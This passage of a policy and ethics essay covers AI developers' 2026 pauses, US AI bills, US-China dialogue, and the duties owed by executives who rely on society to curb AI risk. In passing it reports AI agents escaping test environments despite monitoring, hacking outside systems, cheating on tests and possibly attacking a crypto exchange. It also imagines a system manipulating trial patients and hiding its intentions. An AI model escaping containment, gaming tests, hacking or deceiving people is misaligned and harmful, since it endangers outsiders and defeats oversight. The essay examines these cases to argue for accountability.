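Bessent had said that America could not pause because China would not, but the two governments did begin to talk. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that a September summit had produced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After another meeting in November, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

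An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It would not itself slow development, but governments that report accidents to each other may find it easier to negotiate limits later.

#### The midterms and the bills

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that AI had decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. Transformer still thought strong legislation had become much more likely, because AI safety groups had done well and industry groups badly.

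Voters had become more concerned about AI, as Pichai's argument requires, but mostly about other dangers than those that worried Pachocki and Amodei. A Congress that wants to lower electricity bills might restrict data centres but do nothing about the testing of frontier models.

Members of Congress had put forward several proposals by then, but none was law on 4 December. The table's information on the last three comes from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each of these three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

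| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Would outlaw superintelligence |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

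Most measures in the last of these would take 18 months to start, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would not apply until about July 2028. Amodei's warning about a swarm that could seize the internet was for March to September 2027. He may be wrong about the date, but someone who believes him cannot count on that law to take effect in time.

The proposals also divide people who want a federal law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute about a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) insisted that any federal law must override state rules. Amodei wants the opposite, a federal law that is "a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Critics of the Sanders-Casar bill object to its whole purpose, as the title of the R Street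 Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) shows.

### What the companies did

#### Anthropic

In September TechRadar complained that nobody could name a model that would arrive later because of the new caution. Anthropic provided an example on 30 November, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which presented five principles for a federal law and described steps the company had taken on its own. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

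Constantin (2026) also reported, in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, which had delayed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building stronger models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 had already reported in September, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), that about 150 Anthropic product engineers were moving to security and reliability teams.

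These steps set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also seems to go beyond what Anthropic's written policy requires. Constantin noted that the company had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If that is the threshold in its safety policy, the conditional promises described earlier now apply, but neither of the situations in which they require a delay seems to hold.

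Anthropic also began to let in outside evaluators. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, which reported publicly in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. This partly answers Karpf's fear that evaluators inside a company would lose their independence, since the finding gave the public a reason to worry about Anthropic's work. The finding does not show that METR could stop a training run it thought dangerous.

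##### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasted it with the 60 to 90 days he wants Congress to consider for the whole industry, and presented the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep investors happy.

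The more useful the new model is, the more such a wait slows a company. Researchers can keep using the old model in the meantime, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the new model would let them work r times as fast, a wait of W days delays its successor by W × (1 − 1/r) days.

| Wait | Delay if the new model speeds research up by 20% | Delay if it doubles the speed of research |
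|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

A waiting period therefore has the advantage of slowing a company most when self-improvement is fastest. But 14 days is too short to slow Anthropic much. Even if a new model doubled the speed of research, waiting 14 days to use it would delay its successor by only a week. METR's near-doubling compares AI help with none, so the gain from any one new model is probably smaller. The wait may do more good by giving staff and evaluators two weeks to find faults in a model before it starts work on the next one.

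The gap between 14 days and 60 or 90 fits an assurance game, in which each company is willing to slow down if the others do, but a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down could propose the same law. The six-week delay is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because a company with only that motive would have had no reason to accept it.

##### Growth at the same time

Anthropic did not scale back its ambitions. Basu cited a leaked prospectus in which the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Commitments that large will make a long pause much harder to afford.

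The company went public in November at $83 a share. On the morning Amodei announced the six-week delay, the price rose by about 8%, to $98.85. One morning's trading proves little, since other news may have moved the price. Still, investors did not visibly punish the delay, which weakens the argument that market pressure makes any restraint impossible.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI paused again in September. On the 20th, another of its agents escaped from a test environment despite the security improvements made in August. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company had become quicker at noticing an escape but still could not reliably prevent one. It disclosed the escape five days later and stopped training its most advanced models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. 北京商报 reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services for developers kept running during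 the pause, and that OpenAI would abandon the training run involved and start a new one.

Both pauses were real, and no government ordered them, but both came after an accident, when continuing would have been hard to defend. Basu described a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI saw a danger, and the company did not correct course until it had harmed somebody else. The report does not establish why. The executives may have expected others to contain any damage, which would be moral hazard, or thought the warnings were exaggerated.

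Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI gave up a quick source of money by waiting, and avoided some pressure from shareholders. But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It launched new products, including a personal assistant, four days after announcing the second pause. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, the successors to its September models.

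On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. Altman thought every frontier laboratory should make the same commitment. Landymore responded sarcastically, "If only there was someone who could do something about it," because Altman heads one of the biggest laboratories.

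The mockery is a little unfair to a company that had stopped training twice in three months. But OpenAI wrote in the same post that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman's commitment will restrain the company only if someone can tell, before a model is built, that it would take control away from people. OpenAI's record of two escapes is a reason to let outsiders make that judgement.

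#### Google

Hassabis had announced the changes at Google DeepMind with Pichai in their August memo, and by September he was the laboratory's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay but didn't name anything that Google would delay. Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body to test frontier models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. He wrote that the industry would probably have to pay for the body so that it could attract good engineers and afford enough computing power.

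Pichai was among the executives at the White House meeting on the Accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*, and Google signed it. By signing, Google accepted outside evaluators in principle, which is more than Pichai offered in his 2025 interview, although the Accord leaves Google to police itself.

Google's statements about its own progress were harder to interpret. In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in its organisation. On 29 November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build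 its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be accurate if the gains came after October, or if Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. The difference still matters to Pichai's argument. Self-improvement is the danger that most alarmed Amodei and Pachocki, and outsiders trying to judge how far it had gone at Google had two seemingly conflicting accounts from the same laboratory, less than two months apart.

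#### xAI

Musk's endorsement of Amodei's essay did not commit xAI to anything. He had made a more specific suggestion in the summer, when he told the Economist that competitors could examine a model for a week or two to judge whether it was safe to release. He said government officials would struggle to make that judgment, whereas competitors would have an incentive "to keep the others honest".

Rivals have the expertise to test each other's models, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate each other's faults, and a developer might fear that they would copy its methods. An independent laboratory could avoid both problems. Musk could try the idea without a law by having xAI offer its next model to a competitor or an outside tester for two weeks and publish the results. This would also be a way for xAI to keep the promise of outside evaluation that it and the other signatories made in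 the Accord.

### How well the forecast did

The danger became visible, as the first premise of Pichai's argument requires, but in large part because of luck and voluntary disclosure. The agents in the July accident attacked another company, which made the accident difficult to hide. OpenAI later admitted dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In September an outside research firm, Transluce, found signs that one of OpenAI's agents might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange, and OpenAI had not reported this. A similar failure that stayed inside a company's own computers might never have alarmed anyone.

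Visible danger then brought some people together. The endorsements of 12 September came 53 days after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, which is very fast for an industry whose leaders rarely agree. Meta, Nvidia and the White House were not part of the agreement. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that even Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

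Binding action was much slower. Some 136 days after the disclosure, the federal government had produced a voluntary review, a voluntary Accord and a dialogue with China. This is disappointing but only weak evidence that Congress will never act. Suppose that in July someone saw a 50% chance that the warnings would lead to a federal law within two years. Suppose also that such a law, if it was coming, had a 10% chance of passing by early December and a 70% chance by the end of 2027. Seeing no law by early December should lower that person's estimate only from 50% to 47%, while seeing none by the end of 2027 should lower it to 23%.

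Pichai could also reply that the July accident was only a mild warning. Nobody died, and the agents were trying to cheat on a test. His forecast concerns a danger so great that all of humanity would see it, and a worse accident might bring a stronger response. That may be true, but this defense makes the forecast almost impossible to test in time. Whenever the response is weak, a defender can say the danger was not yet plain enough, and the accident that settles the question might be one that nobody can correct.

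The episode is harder still to interpret because some of the warnings came from the companies' own leaders. In Pichai's account, humanity sees the danger and responds. In 2026 much of the alarm came from Pachocki, Coxon, Amodei and Altman, who were building the systems they warned about. A company whose chief executive is raising the alarm is hardly just waiting for society to notice. But the companies therefore partly prompted the response, so it offers little assurance about what society would do if they kept quiet.

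Warnings from AI developers may also weaken the response. Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering share offerings when Amodei wrote his first essay, so some listeners suspected a sales pitch or an attempt to write the rules. Congress might have done more if the same warning had come from an independent inspector. One episode isn't enough to tell, because no one can observe how Congress would have responded to the accident without the essays.

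Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed accidents and interrupted training, and Anthropic moved many people to safety work. But both still looked to governments and rivals for a slowdown longer than a few weeks. That dependence is reasonable if a longer delay by one company would achieve little, but since September neither company has been able to assume that help will come. A developer that counts on society to correct course promptly in 2027 can no longer say, as it could have in 2025, that nobody has tried raising the alarm. The industry's leaders raised it together, and almost three months later no new federal law required any of them to slow down.

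## What stated optimism asks of the speaker's own company

When Pichai said he was optimistic because humanity would rise to the moment, he promised nothing on Google's behalf. But how well humanity responds depends partly on companies like Google, which see dangerous test results first, decide when to release the next model, and employ lobbyists who can help pass or defeat a law. An executive who counts on other people to reduce the danger may therefore already have obligations to them.

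### The argument and its weak points

The case for such a duty has four premises:

1. The executive thinks the risk is high unless other people act.
2. The executive's reason for going ahead depends on their acting.
3. The company controls things those people need, such as information, time and political room.
4. Anyone who relies on a joint effort owes it a fair share and must not obstruct it.

If all four are true, the company has duties now, since a warning or a delay is no use after the disaster.

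Pichai accepted the first premise when he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". Huang and Zuckerberg play down the danger and do not accept that premise, so they have no duties under this argument. They may have other duties, such as checking whether they are right.

One way to test the second premise is to ask what an executive would do after learning for certain that nobody else would ever act. If they would slow down, they have been relying on others. If they would carry on because they believe the company's own safety work is enough, they have not been relying on others, but they should be able to show that the work is enough. If they would carry on without any such assurance, they are not relying on others either, but they are knowingly exposing everyone to a high risk with no reason to think it will go away. Executives can therefore avoid the argument by denying that they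 rely on others, but they then have a harder position to defend.

The third premise is strongest for information, because outsiders cannot act on a test result that a company has kept to itself. A company has less control over time, since it can delay only its own models, and even less over politics, where many others also have influence. But it still controls far more than a philosopher who shares Pichai's optimism, so an AI executive who expresses the same optimism takes on a larger commitment.

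Philosophers disagree most about the fourth premise. The fairness argument described earlier applies only when others are already contributing, and in June 2025 no leading developer was publicly holding back. The duty not to obstruct is easier to defend. A company that relies on society to correct its mistakes may or may not owe a contribution to the institutions that do this, but it must not obstruct them, and it should alert them at the first sign of trouble.

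### When a hopeful belief is blameworthy

William Clifford, an English mathematician and philosopher, asked in an 1877 essay whether it can be wrong to hold a sincere belief. He imagined a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. The owner worries that he ought to pay for an overhaul, but he tells himself that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will surely protect so many families, and that he should not doubt the builders' honesty. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

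Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". The owner had reached his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford added that if the ship had arrived safely, the owner would have been just as guilty and merely "not found out" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2017). By that standard, a developer cannot defend its optimism by pointing out that no catastrophe has happened yet.

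Pichai and the shipowner both trust a protector they do not control. Other people bear most of the risk, and optimism spares each man an expensive delay. But nothing suggests that Pichai stifled his doubts. He voiced some of them on television in 2023, when he said that institutions adapt more slowly than the technology moves.

It is less clear whether he investigated them. The shipowner could have had a carpenter inspect the ship, but an executive cannot inspect humanity's future response. He can still ask governments what they would do with a warning and how long it would take them. Past dangers offer mixed evidence. After a treaty in 1987, countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but they have been much slower to cut greenhouse gases. One way to test a convenient belief is to ask whether the believer would accept evidence of the same quality in ordinary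 business. Google, for example, would not build a data centre without knowing who would supply the electricity and when.

The philosopher William James disagreed with Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896), arguing that some beliefs help to make themselves true. A few robbers can loot a train, he wrote, because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists before anyone else joins him. If every passenger believed that the others would resist too, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. If the AI race is an assurance game, it may be similar, and Pichai's confidence in humanity could do some good. But a passenger's faith helps only because it leads him to resist, and Pichai described no change that his optimism would make to Google's plans.

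### How much a company owes when others do nothing

Fair play cannot explain why anyone should help create rules that do not exist yet, but another duty Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) can. He argued that everyone should comply with the just institutions that apply to them, and should help set up just arrangements that are missing if they can do so without sacrificing too much. They owe this even if they have not accepted any benefit. An AI executive would therefore have to help build a competent regulator instead of waiting for one to appear. Rawls had individuals in mind, so the duty falls most clearly on the executives themselves. He did not specify how much sacrifice is too much.

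In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) is unsure whether it can be right to build superintelligence because one would do it more safely than a competitor. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that job must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

In the 1990s, the philosopher Liam Murphy proposed that when people share a duty to help others, none of them has to give up more than they would if everyone did their part. Suppose four equally rich companies together owe $12 billion for public testing of AI models, or $3 billion each. If two refuse to pay, the other two still owe only $3 billion each, although they may choose to pay more.

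Murphy's limit is measured by what a company loses, so a company that slows down alone reaches it sooner than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting costs a company $20 million a day if all its rivals wait too, and $80 million a day if it waits alone and loses customers to them. It would then lose $1.2 billion in a 60-day wait by everybody, and the same amount in 15 days alone. On these figures, Anthropic's 14-day wait would cost it nearly as much as its full share of the 60-day industry-wide wait that Amodei wants.

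But Murphy was describing a duty to help, and he did not claim that other people's failures permit anyone to do harm. A factory that leaks poison into a river must stop its leak even if every other factory on the river is leaking. A developer that slows work on a dangerous model is mostly ceasing to endanger people, so Murphy's limit does not excuse it from doing more. The limit applies better to shared costs, such as paying for public tests of everyone's models.

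In a 2010 article about climate change, Marion Hourdequin argued that integrity requires people who are politically committed to a collective solution to cut their own emissions too, because their conduct should fit what they ask of others. Other philosophers had doubted this, including Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argued in 2005 that individuals should press their governments to act but have no duty to give up a Sunday drive for pleasure, since one car makes no difference to the climate. *Climate Change and Individual Duties*, a review of this debate, calls this lack of effect "causal inefficacy". Causal inefficacy is a weak excuse for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and one dangerous model could do enormous damage by itself.

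Anthropic would have to do more under Hourdequin's reasoning than under Murphy's. A company that wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 days should, on the face of it, wait 60 days itself. Amodei could answer that he recommends waiting together, and that Anthropic will wait once its rivals must. That position is consistent, but a company that cared about integrity would still follow its own proposal as far as it could manage.

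Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects all conditions. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever rivals do. He compares the race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver has to stop rather than just slow down. His principle is hard to deny if a company's own conduct will decide whether the disaster happens, but it is less clearly right if a rival would cause the same disaster a month later.

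Rawls, Murphy and Hourdequin would all expect a company to do at least its own share, whatever its rivals do. The company can therefore start on the duties below without first deciding how much more it owes.

### Duties a company could meet now

#### Disclose signs of danger early

People cannot respond to a danger they have not heard about, so a company that counts on society to correct course has a duty to report the problems it finds. Outsiders can test whether it does so by comparing the date its staff first noticed a problem with the date the company reported it. OpenAI took one day to report a problem in July 2026 and five days in September, but it later admitted dozens of other incidents.

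The company should also release enough of its records for others to reach their own conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin says that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress, blamed a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which its model Claude had hacked outsiders, and later walked the letter back. Congress had heard about the incidents, but the company's explanation made them seem less alarming than they may have been.

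#### Say what evidence would make it stop

Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a significant commitment from the head of a frontier developer, but it depends on the company's own beliefs. Clifford's shipowner would also have kept his ship in port if he had believed it was unsafe. Amodei did not say what would change his mind.

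A stopping rule is clear enough if an outsider could tell from the test results alone whether the company should stop. For example, a developer could promise to halt training if a model tried to disable its own monitoring in more than one test in a thousand, and to restart only when an independent laboratory confirmed the repair. The company should publish the rule before running the tests, when it does not yet know which rule would suit it.

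#### Leave time for others to react

Suppose a company notices a worrying ability in a model and tells the government a month later. The government needs six months to decide what to do, but the company plans to begin training a stronger model five months after noticing the problem. The company would have to delay training by two months for the government to decide first. If it had reported the problem immediately, a one-month delay would have been enough.

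A company that says it expects society to correct course should leave outsiders enough time in its own schedule to do so. In 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories took 53 days after OpenAI's disclosure to agree publicly that development should slow down, and after 136 days the federal government had still made no binding rule. Lotz reported that Anthropic postponed its next model for at least 42 days.

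Anthropic's wait before using a new model in research gives outsiders much less time. Häggström calculates that if the world is six generations of models away from losing control of AI, waiting 14 days after each one would gain 84 days, assuming no progress happens during the wait. If researchers instead keep working with the old model, and each new one would double their speed, the total gain is only 42 days.

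#### Not fight the rules it counts on

Outsiders can test a company's stated optimism by comparing what the company asks for in private with what its leaders say in public. Lobbying records from 2024 and 2025 showed that the two can differ widely.

Anthropic faced this comparison in October 2026, when the press obtained its draft of a federal AI safety bill. According to Calvin's list, the draft had good provisions but would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. He said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, that only a few congressional offices had received the draft, and that it left out some of what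 the company wanted.

Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and in November he wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He may have changed his mind or corrected his staff. A company could avoid this doubt by publishing every draft bill on the day it gives it to legislators.

#### Make conditional promises that others can check

A credible conditional promise needs a trigger, named rivals, a way to check and consequences for backing out. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) adds that such promises may be harder to keep than people assume. A company that has promised to pause if its rivals do must judge from ambiguous evidence whether they have paused, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

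Irving prefers a company to pause first, on its own terms, and to resume training if others do not follow. During the pause, its staff would work on alignment and products. A developer could announce a 60-day pause, say which rivals must join for the pause to continue, and name the auditor who will decide whether they have. It would know its obligations from the first day and would risk losing at most 60 days.

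### Bearing more of the loss

A developer that expects others to absorb the damage from a disaster should be willing to bear more of it itself. Outsiders can check whether the company supports laws that would make it pay for damage even when it had followed standard practice, and whether it has the money or insurance to pay.

#### Strict liability

Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American law usually holds an AI developer liable only for negligence. Victims must prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented their injury. Courts rarely ask whether the activity itself was reasonable. If a driver hits somebody with an SUV, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether OpenAI had run the usual tests on a model, but probably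 not whether OpenAI should have built it.

The law is stricter about abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for any resulting injuries, even if they took reasonable care. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way because nobody yet knows which precautions are sufficient.

Suppose a model would earn its developer $2 billion but, after every standard precaution, still has a 5% chance of causing $60 billion of damage. The expected damage is $3 billion. Under negligence law, a careful developer pays none of it, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $1 billion overall, so it holds the model back until it finds better precautions.

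Amodei's proposals do not go this far. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which he opposes any weakening of existing liability and wants regulation as well. But he would hold companies responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", which is the negligence standard. Under it, a company that took all the customary precautions and still caused a disaster might owe its victims nothing.

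Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it owns. Weil therefore proposes charging companies punitive damages for near misses, smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. He imagines an AI system that struggles to recruit patients honestly for a drug trial and manipulates them into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a similar but more cunning system might hide its intentions until it could do far greater harm.

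This works only if near misses are common. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $16 trillion, which is one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. If 1,000 near misses occur for every such catastrophe, a court could charge $16 billion for each near miss, and the largest developers could pay. If only ten occur, the charge would have to be $1.6 trillion, which would bankrupt almost any company. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do with drugs.

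Punitive damages would also give a company a reason to conceal its near misses, despite the duty to disclose them. A law could reduce this problem by setting much lower damages for an accident that the company reports within days than for one that outsiders discover.

#### Making rivals share the bill

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the funds through which American insurers cover the debts of failed competitors. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which regulators could estimate from measures like its computing power and AI revenue.

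Suppose a developer causes $1,000 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion, and its three rivals must cover the rest in proportion to their risk shares. Rivals with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would owe $450 billion, $270 billion and $180 billion. If there is a 1% chance of such an accident each year, the rival with the largest share expects to lose $4.5 billion a year to the developer's carelessness. That rival would save money by spending $1 billion a year on safety tools for the developer, if the tools halved the risk.

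Friedman's plan discourages free-riding because a company gains financially when it shares its safety research. It has less effect on the company that causes the accident, which loses everything it owns with or without the plan. Under the suggested formula, a developer with a great deal of computing power and revenue would owe a large share even if it were unusually careful, so the formula should include the results of independent safety tests. A disaster could also be too large for the whole industry to pay for.

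#### Insurance

An insurer can make a company more careful or less careful, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats the result as a balance. Cover weakens the company's reason to take care, but inspections, higher premiums for bad practices and refusals to insure can offset this. Insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. But they sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or encourage policyholders to comply superficially and hide information.

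Trout thinks insurance is most likely to do more good than harm for frontier AI if the law requires a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, preferably one they own together. A single insurer would not have to lower its standards to compete. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the developer would then be insuring itself. A broad requirement covering routine accidents at many companies would do less good, because customers and ordinary liability already discourage such accidents.

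Buying insurance fulfills a company's duty to bear more of the loss only if the premium falls when the company takes more care, because a flat premium is a business expense that stays the same however careful the company is.

### Three objections

#### A forecast is not a promise

If Pichai's company takes fewer precautions because he predicts that society will step in, it should at least tell the public when it will need that help, and it must not obstruct the people who would provide it. These duties come from relying on the prediction. Pichai could say that he was asked for an opinion and gave one, and doing so would not by itself oblige him to make the prediction come true.

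He could also withdraw the forecast. He would then be saying that the risk is high and that he does not know whether anyone will reduce it, which is a stronger reason for Google to be careful.

#### Directors owe duties to shareholders

American courts generally defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith, even if it reduces profits for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom than most companies because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Alphabet, Google's parent, is an ordinary corporation, but its directors could still reasonably decide that avoiding a catastrophe is good for shareholders.

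Many of those owners have more to lose elsewhere. A pension fund might have 5% of its money in Alphabet and the rest in other companies. A reckless model that raised Alphabet's value by 20% would increase the fund's value by 1%. If the model also had a 2% chance of destroying the whole economy, the fund's expected loss would be twice that gain.

The law limits how much a company can give away, and investors might revolt if directors announced an indefinite halt. Shareholder duties are therefore a better reason to support legislation than to oppose it, because directors don't have to justify the cost of obeying a law.

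#### Restraint hands the lead to the less careful

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that losing the lead might make everyone less safe, because safety takes money and time that only a company with a lead can spare. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause now would use up the lead too early.

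This objection is strong against a long pause by one company but much weaker against the other duties, because reporting an accident promptly, publishing a stopping rule or dropping a lobbying campaign barely slows a company down. With Irving's limited pause, a company would risk losing only a few weeks.

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a more ambitious version of Decker's argument. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) as a plan for the companies that care most about safety to build as large a lead as they can, then pause together and spend the lead on making their most powerful AI safe. Buterin objects that people who simply want America to dominate would follow almost the same plan. He thinks people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, and that a world in which every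 group races because it considers itself the good one is more dangerous.

Alexander replied that he would prefer a pause to racing. In a passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says his first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most serious about safety. The plan also requires a lead long enough to be useful. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

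### The "Race to the Top" and its critics

Amodei's main defence is that Anthropic already does more than its share and can do so only because it competes. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic sought a middle way, which he calls a race to the top.

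Amodei explained in November how this is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Good practices also attract good staff. When someone accepts a job because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply the same pressure. He denies that he means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

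In his view, the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well societies govern it. Carefully built systems could also help defend against carelessly built ones. So a company should judge itself by whether the world is safer than it would be without the company.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how he could be right. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 27.1%. A fourth developer enters with a 4% risk, and the others follow its example and reduce theirs to 7%. The total falls to 22.8%, even though one more company could now cause a catastrophe. If the newcomer also speeds up the race, so that the others' risk falls only to 9%, the total rises to 27.7%. The newcomer lowers the total risk only if it brings each rival's risk below about 8.8%.

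Amodei acknowledges this tension, writing that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Replying to Calvin in October, he listed sacrifices Anthropic had made in the previous year. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it had supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, delayed a model called Mythos, added strict filters against biological weapons, clashed with the Department of War, refused to sell to companies based in China, and contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, concedes that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

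#### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic sets an example on safety but also races to superintelligence, and that it leads its rivals to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for systems much more capable than today's. If he is right, bringing every company up to those standards would not justify speeding up the race.

Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small. He agrees that safeguards solve most problems with current models. He doubts that the same approach will work for superintelligence, and no company can yet show that it will.

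Mowshowitz also has a smaller doubt about recruitment. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices because they think the company wants to hear it, and its rivals may then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. He still thinks the effect is usually good.

Amodei wrote in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This gives his critics another argument, because it implies that Anthropic could slow down, lose first place and keep part of its influence. According to Calvin, Anthropic had said after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place", one of the remarks that Amodei later agreed the company could have handled better.

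Rivals can also copy a company when it weakens its safety commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned that loosening these commitments speeds up development, and that the faster race gives every company a reason to loosen them further. If Anthropic's good practices influence the industry as strongly as Amodei believes, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally may have influenced the industry too.

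#### "Not a safe AI company"

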